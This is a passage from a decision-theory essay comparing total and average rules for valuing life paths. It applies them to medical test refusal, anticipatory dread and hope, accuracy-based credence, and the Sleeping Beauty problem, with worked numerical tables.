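The adder therefore looks if o + G > 0, and the averager looks if o + G > A. In the example, o + G is 7.2 and A is 7.67, so the adder looks and the averager doesn't. The averager's condition is the same as the earlier one for adding a node to a path, except that it also counts what the new node adds elsewhere. If paths of the same plan differ in length, the averager has to calculate each path's average separately.

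Of the adder's 7.2 extra units, 6.8 come from having another node, not from the treatment. She would take the test even if there were no treatment, for an expected total of 29.8, and she would have a reason to repeat it the next day, when she would learn nothing new from it. With the treatment available, she would refuse the test only if bad news were worth less than −34, whereas the averager would refuse it if bad news were worth less than about 4.3.

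The averager's refusal also depends on how long the final condition lasts. If it lasted for two nodes instead of one, treatment would help twice and o + G would be 7.6. The expected average without the test would be 30/4 = 7.5, so she would take the test. In this example, she prefers ignorance only when the benefits of knowing are very brief. If treatment could relieve a serious illness for years, she would usually have enough reason to take the test.

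Whether she takes the test also depends on her past. If the first two nodes were worth 7 each instead of 8, the expected average without the test would be 7, and she would take the test even though its possible results were the same.

After a bad past, the averager's preference for ignorance can reverse, so that it seeks knowledge it can't use. Suppose a path has two nodes at −8, and the agent can add an observation worth −4 that affects no choice. Looking changes the total from −16 to −20 and the average from −8 to about −6.67. The adder doesn't look, because −4 is below 0, but the averager does, because −4 is above −8.

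### Keeping the number of nodes fixed

In the patient's tree, refusing the test makes her path shorter. But a patient who refuses the test usually does something else that afternoon. Suppose she has an ordinary node with utility 8 where the test would have been, so that every path has four nodes.

| Plan | Expected total | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| No test, ordinary node at 8 | 31 | 7.75 |
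| Test, bad news worth 2 | 30.2 | 7.55 |
| Test, bad news worth 7 | 31.2 | 7.8 |

If bad news is worth 2, both rules reject the test. The news is worth 6 units less than an ordinary node and has a probability of 0.2, so the expected loss is 1.2, and treatment recovers only 0.4 of it. If bad news is worth 7, the expected loss is 0.2, and both rules favour the test. Both rules switch at a value of 6.

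If w is the utility of whatever would otherwise fill the slot, both the adder and the averager look when o + G > w. This condition doesn't depend on the patient's past. It also doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, because adding a constant to every node raises o and w equally. The adder and the averager originally disagreed only because of the extra node. An adder compares that node with 0 and an averager compares it with her average, but the utility of the real alternative may be neither.

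In this example, the alternative is an ordinary node worth 8, which happens to be close to the patient's expected average of 7.67. By the standard of the fixed slot, the averager was therefore right to refuse the test and the adder was wrong to accept it. With a different past, the averager could have been the one who was wrong. If the first two nodes were worth 2 each, her average without the test would be about 3.7. She would then accept the test in the tree with no ordinary node in the slot, although by the standard of the fixed slot, refusing it would still be better by 0.8 units.

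### Whether an observation should count as a node

One might object that the example shouldn't count the observation as a node. In an ordinary decision tree, learning something is only a branching that takes no time and has no utility, so it adds nothing to the sum or the count. If the test worked like that, the patient's expected total would rise from 23 to 23.4 and her expected average from 7.67 to 7.8. Both rules would then favour the test, as the theorem requires.

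The objection is right that a node shouldn't exist merely because somebody learns something. People learn things all the time, and how many observations to draw as separate nodes is as arbitrary as whether to split the traveller's view into two. But dropping the node also drops the distress of hearing bad news, which was the patient's reason for hesitating. If the distress is real, its utility still has to be included somewhere in the tree.

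The distress of bad news could be counted in the node during which she feels it. Bad news makes the observation node 6 units worse than an ordinary one, so we can subtract 6 from the last node of an ill patient who has had the test. This changes the 5 to −1 and makes her path 8-8-(−1). The test then gives an expected total of 22.2, compared with 23 without it, and an expected average of 7.4, compared with 7.67. Refusing the test is therefore better under both rules, and the test lowers the expected total by 0.8, just as it did with the fixed slot. So we can count the distress without keeping the extra node, and the rules still agree.

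Another option is to keep the observation node but weight it by its duration. Suppose each of the other nodes lasts a month, and the utilities are rates per month. If hearing and absorbing the news adds d months to the path, the averager takes the test when

(23.4 + 6.8d) / (3 + d) > 23/3,

which holds when d is below about 0.46. She therefore refuses only if the news takes up more than about two weeks, and only if those weeks are additional to the three months. A phone call that lasts ten minutes would hardly affect her average, however unpleasant it was at the time. If the distress lasts longer than the call, the later nodes have to include it.

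Some observations do make a path longer. A traveller may take a detour to look at the weather from a ridge and still have her whole original route ahead of her, or a player may use an extra turn to look at a card before the game goes on as usual. In such cases the extra node is real, and the two rules disagree about it. They would disagree in the same way about a detour for a mediocre lunch, because the averager is averse to adding anything worth less than her average. A painful observation is one example, but she has no aversion to information as such.

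### Leaving unknown outcomes out of the count

So far, refusing to look has not removed any bad outcome from the calculation. The patient who refuses the test still has a 20% chance of a final node at 3, and her expected average of 7.67 includes it. But "ignorance" can also mean disregard of a fact, as Kornhauser notes in an essay on deliberate ignorance. Someone who calculates a total or an average from known outcomes only can leave out an outcome that happened.

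Leaving an outcome out of a sum has the same effect as counting it as worth 0, while leaving it out of an average has the same effect as counting it as worth the average of the rest. In each row of this table, the third outcome happens but nobody knows about it.

| Outcomes | True total | Total of known outcomes | True average | Average of known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 3 | 19 | 16 | 6.33 | 8 |
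| 8, 8, −5 | 11 | 16 | 3.67 | 8 |
| −8, −8, −4 | −20 | −16 | −6.67 | −8 |

Someone who wants a high figure for known outcomes has a reason to leave out the 3 if she averages, but not if she adds. She has a reason to leave out the −5 under either rule. In the last row, leaving out the −4 raises the total but lowers the average, so she has a reason to leave it out only if she adds.

This kind of ignorance can be attractive even when finding out is free, painless and useful, and the number of outcomes is fixed. Imagine a charity that has made three grants and knows that the first two were worth 8 each. The third will be worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 3 otherwise, and an evaluation would let the charity raise the 3 to 5. The evaluation takes no time from anything else and upsets nobody, so it has no node of its own in the decision tree.

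| | True total | Total of known outcomes | True average | Average of known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't evaluate | 23 | 16 | 7.67 | 8 |
| Evaluate | 23.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Both rules favour the evaluation when applied to the true figures. If the charity averages only what it knows, it will skip the evaluation and keep its score of 8, even though skipping it lowers the third grant's expected utility. The charity would skip any evaluation that left that expected utility below 8, however much good the evaluation did, so the prospect of hearing bad news doesn't explain the choice.

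If the charity added up only the known outcomes, it would evaluate the third grant whenever it expected the grant to be worth more than 0 afterwards. It would do so even if the evaluation disrupted the project so badly that its expected utility fell from 7 to 1, because an unknown 7 adds nothing to the score. But it would avoid the evaluation if it expected a result below 0, so adding gives it the same reason as averaging to stay ignorant of harmful outcomes.

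The mistake in both cases is to let what somebody knows determine which outcomes count. If the charity includes the third grant at its expected utility of 7 until it learns more, skipping the evaluation scores a total of 23 or an average of 7.67. Doing the evaluation scores 23.4 or 7.8, so it is the better choice under either rule.

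## Dread and hope as utility at nodes

In the patient's tree, hearing bad news had a utility of 2 and hearing good news had a utility of 8, probably because news changes what she expects. She may feel no worse physically on the day of a bad result, but from then on she dreads the illness. We can represent this by giving a waiting node a belief-dependent utility v(p), where p is the agent's probability of a good outcome.

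Here v(p) measures only the dread or hope that the agent feels while she waits, so adding it to the utilities of later nodes doesn't double count them, as adding an evaluation of the node's prospects would. Someone who dreads an illness for a month suffers that dread even if it was caused by a laboratory error, and if she does fall ill, she suffers the illness as well.

### News with no practical use

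Suppose a student has a 50% chance of a scholarship. The committee has already decided and will write to her in three weeks, but a friend on the committee could tell her today. She can't act on the information.

If she asks, her probability goes to 1 or to 0 with equal chances, so its expected value stays at 0.5. No news changes the expected probability of someone who updates correctly, because if she expected the news to raise her probability on balance, she should have raised it already. But the expected value of v(p) can change.

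| Utility of a waiting week | Without the news | Expected, with the news |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 10p | 5 | 5 |
| Concave: 10√p | 7.07 | 5 |
| Convex: 10p² | 2.5 | 5 |

With the concave v, bad news would hurt her more than good news would please her, so she would rather not ask. With the convex v, the reverse is true, so she would ask. Both preferences follow from Jensen's inequality, which also covers news that only shifts p a little. Preferring not to ask doesn't conflict with the theorem on free information, because that theorem assumes that learning leaves the utility of every path unchanged.

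Adders and averagers agree about all this. If k waiting nodes are still to come and every path has T nodes, the news changes the expected total by

k × (E[v(p′)] − v(p)),

where p′ is the probability after the news. It changes the expected average by the same amount divided by T. With the concave v, asking costs the student 3 × 2.07 = 6.2 units of total utility, and her average falls by 6.2/T. Both rules also imply that someone with a convex v wants useless news as early as possible, because more waiting nodes then benefit from it.

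As long as the news doesn't change the number of nodes, only the curvature of v matters, not whether waiting is pleasant. Subtracting 10 from v would turn all the student's hope into dread, but every difference in the table would stay the same.

### Feelings that depend on the plan

In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) extended expected utility theory to feelings of anticipation and showed that these feelings can make an agent inconsistent over time.

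Tomorrow a climber will choose between an easy route worth 5 and a dangerous one with an expected utility of 6. Tonight is worth 0 if she expects to take the easy route and −2 if she expects to take the dangerous one.

| Plan | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Easy route | 0 + 5 = 5 | 2.5 |
| Dangerous route | −2 + 6 = 4 | 2 |

Under both rules, the easy route is the better plan. But by tomorrow morning, nothing she does can change how the night felt, so she will take the dangerous route for the extra unit. If she foresees this, she will lie awake tonight and end up with a total of 4. She would therefore give up anything less than 1 unit to make the dangerous route unavailable.

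The climber can't prevent the reversal by continuing to count past nodes, as an averager who looks only ahead could, because her night is the same whichever route she takes in the morning. Adding doesn't help her either. Node utilities that depend on expectations depend on the agent's plan, so an adder can no longer take them as given when choosing between plans.

### Why a patient might avoid the doctor

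When information is useful, a patient has to weigh her fear of bad news against better treatment. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, models this choice. The patient's future health is s − l, where s is the best health that her condition allows and l is what she loses if the treatment doesn't suit the condition. If she learns s, she can choose the right treatment and l is zero. If she doesn't, she has to pick one treatment for all the possibilities. Her utility now is u(expected health), given what she knows. She avoids the doctor if

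u(expected health without learning s) > E[u(s)].

Suppose u is the square root of expected health, and s is equally likely to be 100 or 36. Suppose also that if she doesn't learn which, guessing at the treatment lowers her health by 3.2 units on average. If she learns s, her expected utility is (10 + 6)/2 = 8. If she doesn't, her expected health is 68 − 3.2 = 64.8, which has a utility of 8.05. So she skips the visit, although it would cost nothing and would improve her expected health.

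Now suppose the possible diagnoses are closer together, at 76 and 60, and that the cost of guessing shrinks in proportion.

| Possible health | Cost of guessing | Utility if she learns | Utility if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 36 | 3.2 | 8.00 | 8.05 |
| 76 or 60 | 0.8 | 8.23 | 8.20 |

In the less serious case, she goes to the doctor. Kőszegi proves a general version of this result. When the spread of possible diagnoses shrinks to a quarter, the benefit of the right treatment shrinks to about a quarter, but the utility lost to fear shrinks to about a sixteenth, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. Anxiety can therefore keep patients away only when the news might be very bad. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis predicts the opposite, since a serious symptom usually makes a visit more valuable. Kőszegi cites two studies that fit his prediction. In one,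 women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a professional than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. In the other, women with a family history of breast cancer tended to wait longer than women without one.

This avoidance has limits. If guessing at the treatment would leave the patient's expected health no better than the worst diagnosis with proper care (36 in the first row), she will seek a diagnosis no matter how frightened she is. She also has no reason to avoid a diagnosis if every condition she might have is fully curable, because then none of the possible results is bad news. And anxiety of this kind gives her no reason to neglect sunscreen or a hard hat, since she can use them without learning anything.

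Kőszegi shows that an anxious patient goes to the best doctor available or to none, rather than to a bad doctor who would tell her less, under three conditions. Her aversion to information must be the same at all levels of expected health, the diagnosis must follow a normal distribution, and the loss from a wrong treatment must grow in proportion to the error. If a large amount of information is then worth the anxiety, the slightly larger amount that a better doctor provides is worth it too.

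The patient in this model gets all her utility from one period of anticipation. Kőszegi points out that she would behave the same way if she also cared about her actual health in the next period, because u can include that concern. In both versions, seeing the doctor doesn't change the number of periods, so the model works equally well for an adder and an averager.

### Choosing what to believe

Kőszegi's patient has accurate beliefs and protects her feelings by not learning more. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, consider people whose beliefs are biased in whatever way makes their lives go best. Optimism makes waiting more pleasant, but it also leads to worse decisions. The people in the model don't know that their beliefs are biased. They also can't believe that something impossible will happen, so somebody can be sure of winning a lottery only if she has a ticket.

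The best beliefs are usually somewhat too optimistic. Suppose that overestimating a probability by b adds 10b to a person's well-being through hope and subtracts 50b² through bad decisions. A bias of 0.01 adds 0.1 and subtracts only 0.005. The best bias is 0.1, which adds 1 and subtracts 0.5. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, the good state of a market has a true probability of 0.75, but no investor believes this. Instead, 78% of investors put it at 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being.

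Their definition of well-being includes a time-average:

W = E[(1/T) × (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T)].

F_t is how a person feels in period t. It depends on the utility she then expects from her whole life, based on her own probabilities, and can include memories and present enjoyment as well as anticipation. The outer expectation uses the true probabilities.

Dividing by T has no effect on which beliefs are best, although it makes this look like the average rule. T is the same whatever the person believes and does, so dividing by it only rescales a sum. In the two-period investment problem, apart from a common discount factor, W is half of what the investor expects by her own beliefs plus half of what she would expect by the true probabilities. Doubling both halves would not change the best belief. The division is convenient because it makes W equal the person's own expected utility if her beliefs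 are accurate.

Unequal weights would change the best bias from 0.1 to 0.2 if hope counted twice as much in the small example above. Brunnermeier and Parker mention that an earlier version of the paper used a weighted average. Dividing by T would also matter if beliefs could change T, for example if somebody were so sure of her health that she skipped a test and died early. This can't happen in the model because the horizon T is fixed.

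### News that arrives in stages

Adding and averaging both assume that a waiting node's contribution doesn't depend on the other nodes of the path. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, drop this assumption. They assign utility to whole paths of beliefs, again over a fixed number of periods. In the simplest version of their theory, the utility of a path is a weighted average of v(p) over the periods, which is the average rule when the weights are equal. They prove that a person always prefers more information at every date if and only if v is convex and the utility of the path has this additive form.

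*The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gives a reason to doubt the additive form. At the University of Maryland, 125 students each chose one of three boxes on a screen. In one problem a single box contained $10, and in another two boxes contained $10 each. Each student decided whether to open her own box first or last, with a minute between boxes. The order couldn't change what she won.

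With one prize, a student who opens her own box last starts with a 1/3 chance of winning. If the first box contains the prize, she knows she has lost, and if it is empty, her chance rises to 1/2. With two prizes, she starts at 2/3. If the first box is empty, she knows she has won, and if it contains a prize, her chance falls to 1/2. So the slow option can bring partial good news when there is one prize and partial bad news when there are two.

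The order of the boxes affects only the middle minute, after one box is open and before the next. With one prize, the expected utility of that minute is ⅓v(1) + ⅔v(0) if she opens her own box first and ⅓v(0) + ⅔v(½) if she opens it last. With two prizes, the figures are ⅔v(1) + ⅓v(0) and ⅓v(1) + ⅔v(½). In both problems, opening her own box last is better by

(2v(½) − v(0) − v(1)) / 3.

Anyone who adds or averages v(p) must therefore make the same choice in both problems, unless she is indifferent. A theory on which people enjoy suspense or surprise also implies this, because the two problems are mirror images.

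Many students did not choose this way. According to Gul and colleagues' 2020 paper, more than two-thirds of the participants had a preference about how they found out. Of these, about 60% chose the slow option when it brought partial good news, and about 58% chose the immediate option when the slow one would have brought partial bad news. If the same people had a preference in both problems, at least 18% of them must have chosen differently in the two.

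Gul and his co-authors propose an explanation that gives extra weight to the best and worst moments of a path, much like the peak-end rule for remembered pain. In the following figures, v is the probability of winning.

| | Own box first | Own box last |
|---|---|---|
| One prize, expected peak | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| One prize, expected trough | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two prizes, expected peak | 0.89 | 0.89 |
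| Two prizes, expected trough | 0.44 | 0.39 |

With one prize, the slow option gives some losers a minute with a 1/2 chance of winning before they lose, which raises the peak. With two prizes, it gives some winners a minute with a 1/2 chance before they win, which lowers the trough. Someone who puts positive weight on both the peak and the trough will choose the slow option in the first problem and the immediate one in the second. The economist Emily Oster gives a medical example of the second problem when she asks why a pregnant woman who would probably have the invasive test anyway should first risk a bad screening result and weeks of worry.

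The majorities are modest, though, and other results differ. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond gave all their participants an even chance of winning and found that people generally preferred news that is more decisive when it is good. Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024) warn that choices about the timing of news may reflect how people process information. A student might like to watch the boxes open one by one for reasons unrelated to v(p).

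### A diagnosis that lengthens life

In all these models, knowing and not knowing lead to paths of the same length. The total and average rules can disagree when a test leads to treatment that extends life.

Suppose a woman has a fatal disease without symptoms. If she takes a test, she can get treatment and live for six years, but knowing about the disease lowers the utility of each year from 6 to 4. Without the test, she has three carefree years and then dies suddenly.

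| | Years | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 4-4-4-4-4-4 | 24 | 4 |
| No test | 6-6-6 | 18 | 6 |

Under the total rule, the test lowers her utility by 2 in each of the first three years and then gives her three more years at 4, for a net gain of 6. Under the average rule, the extra years don't raise the average because they are no better than the years before them, so she would refuse the test even if treatment gave her thirty more years at 4.

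The adder's verdict depends on which level of utility counts as zero. If a year at 2 were neutral, the two totals would be equal (six years at 2 above neutral, or three years at 4 above it), and if the neutral level were higher, the adder would refuse as well. Her main question is therefore whether a year spent with the diagnosis is good enough to add value to a life.

The averager's verdict can change if she counts the life she has already had. After n years with an average of A, the test gives her the higher average only if

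A < 2 − 12/n.

For a woman of 50, the average so far would have to be below 1.76.

A real patient doesn't know beforehand whether she is ill. Suppose the chance that she is ill is one in two. If she is healthy, she will live for thirty years, at a utility of 7 if a test has reassured her and 6 if she never finds out.

| | Expected total | Expected average | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 117 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
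| No test | 99 | 6 | 6 |

The averager again decides as if the test had no practical use. She compares a year of uncertainty, worth 6, with an even chance of a year worth 4 or 7, so her choice depends on the concavity of v and not on how long treatment would keep her alive. The ratio rule favours the test because the thirty reassured years make up most of her expected lifespan.

### What refusals can show

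Some people refuse information about their health. Kőszegi reports two studies by Caryn Lerman and colleagues of people at high risk of hereditary cancer. In one, 40% declined a genetic test for susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer. In the other, which concerned a type of colon cancer, 57% declined to learn their results. According to Kőszegi, the results were free and immediately available, and the patients' anonymity was guaranteed. He also cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which 34% of women with breast cancer symptoms waited three months or more before seeking help. Some didn't think the symptoms were serious, while others knew they should see a doctor but were afraid.

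Experiments with less at stake also suggest that people avoid news they expect to be bad. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* reports five experiments with 2,361 participants. People were more inclined to seek information when they expected it to be favourable and when it seemed more important, even if they had no use for it. Investors also check their retirement accounts more often after the market has risen than after it has fallen, which economists call the ostrich effect. Gul and colleagues argue that people sometimes clearly prefer to find out late, citing work by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) on Huntington's disease and by Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) on people who pay to avoid a test result.

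None of this shows that people average. Huntington's disease had no cure when Oster and her colleagues studied it, so an early test could not lengthen a patient's life by leading to a cure. If lifespan is the same either way, an adder with a concave v refuses the test in exactly the same circumstances as an averager with the same v. Useless news about a prize can't distinguish the two rules either.

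Tests for treatable cancers are more promising, because refusing one can shorten a life. But a refusal is ambiguous unless we know how much the knowledge would hurt. In the diagnosis example, suppose knowing about the disease lowers the utility of each year by d. The test then leads to six years at 6 − d instead of three years at 6. An averager refuses if d is above 0, and an adder refuses only if d is above 3. A patient who refuses might be averaging, or she might be adding and expect a diagnosis to make her miserable. She might also doubt that the treatment works, or be as overconfident as Brunnermeier and Parker's investors. Kőszegi doesn't claim that the medical studies prove that anxiety affects patients' decisions, let alone that they support the details of his model.

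To tell adders from averagers, a researcher could ask people how good they expect each year to be with and without a diagnosis, then vary only the number of years that treatment adds. If d is 2, an adder with no other concerns would refuse a test that added one year, since four years at 4 total 16 and three years at 6 total 18, but would accept one that added two. An averager who ignores her past would refuse the test no matter how many years it added.

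## Accuracy of belief as the thing added or averaged

Dread and hope depend on what a person expects, whether or not she is right. Some philosophers give beliefs another kind of value, which depends only on how close the beliefs are to the truth. A person has beliefs at every stage of her life, so each stage is a node with its own accuracy score, and one can add or average the scores along a path. Whether one adds or averages can then affect what she should believe.

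### Scoring a belief

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Brier score is a common measure of a credence's inaccuracy. It is the square of the credence's distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain scores 0.04 if it rains (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²).

If the probability of rain is p and her credence is x, her expected inaccuracy is

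p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero when x = p. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely therefore expects to do best with a credence of 0.8. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Kierland and Monton (2003) point out in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* that plain distance from the truth lacks it. With an 80% chance of rain, a credence of 0.8 has an expected distance of 0.32, but a credence of 1 has an expected distance of 0.2, so scoring by distance rewards exaggeration.

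In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) used accuracy to defend conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning. To conditionalise on some evidence is to set one's new credence in each hypothesis to one's old credence in it given that evidence. They proved that, under certain conditions, no other way of updating has an expected accuracy as high. A plan for updating must give the same credences whenever the evidence is the same, so its expected inaccuracy splits into one part for each possible piece of evidence, and each part can be minimised separately. Given evidence e, the probability of rain is P(rain | e), and a strictly proper score has the best expected value when the credence in rain equals that probability.

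The walker in the Lake District gives rain a probability of 0.5 before she reads the forecast, so her expected inaccuracy is 0.25. If she conditionalises, her credence rises to 0.7 after a forecast of rain, which has probability 0.6, and falls to 0.2 otherwise. Her expected inaccuracy is then 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.19. If she raised her credence only to 0.6 after a forecast of rain, her expected inaccuracy would be higher by 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006.

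Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that the result holds only if the propositions one might learn exclude each other and cover every possibility, and one is certain that whatever one learns is true. The unmarked clock breaks the first condition, because "52 to 54" overlaps with "53 to 55". In general, one maximises expected accuracy by conditionalising on the fact that one has learnt a given proposition, rather than on the proposition itself.

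### A coin that decides how long a life lasts

Greaves and Wallace consider accuracy only at the next stage. Schwarz argues that if accuracy at that stage matters, accuracy at later stages matters too, so we have to combine them. He tests both rules on a case in which a fair coin lands while a woman is asleep. She will die soon after waking if it lands heads and live a long life if it lands tails. She learns nothing about the coin when she wakes, so her credence in heads should clearly still be 1/2.

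Let the heads path have one later stage and the tails path n, and let x be her credence in heads on waking. For any positive weights a and b,

a(1 − x)² + bx² is smallest when x = a / (a + b),

because its slope, 2bx − 2a(1 − x), is zero there.

Suppose first that she never finds out how the coin landed. Schwarz stipulates that, after tails, something makes her forget that heads would have killed her, so she learns nothing about the coin from surviving and keeps her credence x in heads for life. Her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² at one stage if the coin landed heads, and x² at each of n stages if it landed tails.

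- Expected total: ½(1 − x)² + ½nx². The weights are ½ and n/2, so x = 1/(n + 1).
- Expected average: ½(1 − x)² + ½x². The weights are equal, so x = 1/2.

Now suppose she forgets nothing. After one stage she is still alive, so she knows the coin landed tails, and her inaccuracy is zero at each of the other n − 1 stages.

- Expected total: ½(1 − x)² + ½x², so x = 1/2.
- Expected average: ½(1 − x)² + ½(x²/n). The weights are ½ and 1/(2n), so x = n/(n + 1).

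With nine stages after tails, the recommended credences in heads are as follows.

| | Total rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|
| She never finds out | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| She finds out after one stage | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each rule can mislead her when the other doesn't. If she never finds out how the coin landed, the total rule makes her nearly sure of tails, because a wrong belief after tails would count nine times. If she soon finds out, the average rule makes her nearly sure of heads, because a wrong belief after tails would affect only one stage in nine. If she finds out after three of the nine stages, both rules mislead her, with the total rule giving a credence in heads of 1/4 and the average rule 3/4.

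In earlier examples, the rules gave different results because an agent could choose between paths of different lengths. Here the coin determines the length, and she chooses only a credence. Moving the zero point of the accuracy scale therefore makes no difference, since it changes each total by an amount she can't influence. The ratio rule favors the same credence as the total rule, because the expected number of stages is the same whatever she believes.

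An adder can partly defend her rule, because her mistake arises from having one credence serve for many stages. If she can set her credence afresh at each stage, forgets nothing, and her beliefs don't affect her later evidence or lifespan, then her expected total inaccuracy splits into a separate part for each stage. Each part is smallest if she conditionalises on what she knows at that stage, which gives her a credence of 1/2 on waking and 0 from the second stage on. The averager's sum can't be split this way, because the weight of each stage depends on how many others there will be. So adding misleads a reasoner only if her memory lapses or something else interferes, while averaging misleads even a perfect reasoner.

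### Which errors are worth correcting

Someone who doesn't choose her beliefs for their later accuracy might still choose her investigations to make her later beliefs more accurate. According to *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, an experiment may be worth doing even when little of practical importance depends on it, if its result could change what one thinks.

Averaging undervalues the correction of an early error on a long path. Suppose the woman has time for only one of two checks before she wakes to her first stage. One would prevent an inaccuracy of 0.2 at the single stage after heads. The other would prevent an inaccuracy of 0.9 at the first of the nine stages after tails, an error she would otherwise notice by the second stage.

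| | Fall in expected total inaccuracy | Fall in expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the small error after heads | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct the large error after tails | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The adder corrects the large error and the averager corrects the small one. If the large error would last for the whole path, the averager would give it full weight. But she would give a mistake that lasts for all fifty remaining years of a life no more weight than the same mistake in a life with one year left. The adder would count the fifty-year mistake fifty times. That seems a sensible way to decide what to investigate, even though the same kind of weighting gave her the wrong credence in the coin case.

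Averaging accuracy can also make free evidence unattractive. Suppose the coin has a 0.8 chance of heads, the tails path has ten stages, and the woman will find out how the coin landed after the first stage. Before that stage, she can look at evidence that will move her credence in heads to 0.9 or 0.7, with equal chances. Whether or not she looks, she believes what her evidence supports.

| | Expected inaccuracy at first stage, if heads | Same, if tails | Expected total | Expected average |
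|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0448 |
| Look | 0.045 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.0474 |

Looking makes her slightly less accurate if the coin landed heads and much more accurate if it landed tails. The averager divides the benefit after tails by ten, so she prefers not to look. This doesn't contradict the theorem on free information, which assumes that the agent will use the same standard after looking as before. Here she judges the evidence by her average accuracy, but then believes what it supports instead of whatever would maximize that average. If the ten-stage path is the one with probability 0.8, and she never finds out, then the adder, not the averager, prefers not to look.

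The squared (Brier) score is partly responsible. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, measures inaccuracy as minus the logarithm of one's credence in whatever is true. Pruss says in *More on strong open-mindedness* (2026) that a person scored logarithmically has reason to accept free evidence even if she disregards the possibility that she is wrong, but that this isn't always so under the Brier score. He warns that some of his proofs are only in his head. In the woman's case, looking lowers her logarithmic inaccuracy in both columns (from 0.223 to 0.215 after heads and from 1.61 to 1.48 after tails), so she would look under either rule.

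### Sleeping Beauty

The version of the coin case in which the woman never finds out closely resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and then make her forget that she woke. They toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that it should be 1/2.

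Kierland and Monton showed that each answer minimises one kind of expected inaccuracy. With n = 2, the formulas above give 1/3 under the total rule and 1/2 under the average rule.

| Credence in heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

*Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result to every strictly proper score. In Schwarz's case, 1/(n + 1) is plainly wrong because the woman knows it is her first morning. Beauty doesn't know which waking this is, so 1/3 is a serious candidate.

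Kierland and Monton find both answers permissible. An adder says that Beauty should care about being wrong each time she has an opinion. An averager says that she should care only about her present opinion, and has to average over the wakings it might belong to because she doesn't know which one it is. But that average already gives heads a weight of 1/2. Someone who also cares only about her present opinion, but thinks the three possible wakings are equally likely, would expect its inaccuracy to be ⅓(1 − x)² + ⅔x² and would choose 1/3.

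The answer also depends on which wakings are averaged together. Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment every week and Beauty never remembers an earlier waking. If she averages accuracy within each week and then adds the weekly averages, the best credence is still 1/2. If she averages over all her wakings at once, the best credence is 1/2 for one week and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of weeks grows. Over many weeks, nearly every path has about one heads waking for every two tails wakings, so the average rule gives nearly the same answer as the total rule.

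Kierland and Monton also consider a case in which God creates a duplicate of Beauty after tails instead of waking her twice. They think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to make someone else's more accurate. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, uses this case against adding. If Beauty adds up only her own inaccuracy, a second waking counts when it is hers but not when it is her duplicate's. Builes holds that what a person should believe doesn't depend on who is identical with whom over time, and he concludes that this favours averaging. Beauty could instead add the duplicates' inaccuracy to her own, but with 999 duplicates her credence in heads would drop to about one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, she should grow ever more confident that the whole world is constantly splitting into copies, even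 if she first doubted it strongly.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, also averages, but only over the states that directly follow the present one, not over whole futures. He also objects to the total rule, where the zero point matters again because splitting changes the number of believers. If accuracy scores are positive, the rule ranks splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs above staying one person with accurate beliefs. If the scores are negative, it ranks one person with very inaccurate beliefs above many with accurate ones.

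He accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports a credence of 1/3 in heads, so a drawback of his position is that the best credence to plan for on Sunday differs from the one her evidence supports. His view also implies that if she later learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. Kim, in *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, argues that 1/2 fails even by the averager's standard when Beauty's beliefs about the day are included.

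| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Expected inaccuracy if Monday | Inaccuracy if Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's credences | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Rival credences | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.601 | 0.821 |

The rival credences do better whichever day it is, but this calculation assumes that heads and tails are equally likely on a Monday, as the coin's chances suggest. Schwarz's Beauty thinks heads is twice as likely as tails if it is Monday, so the disagreement is about that assumption.

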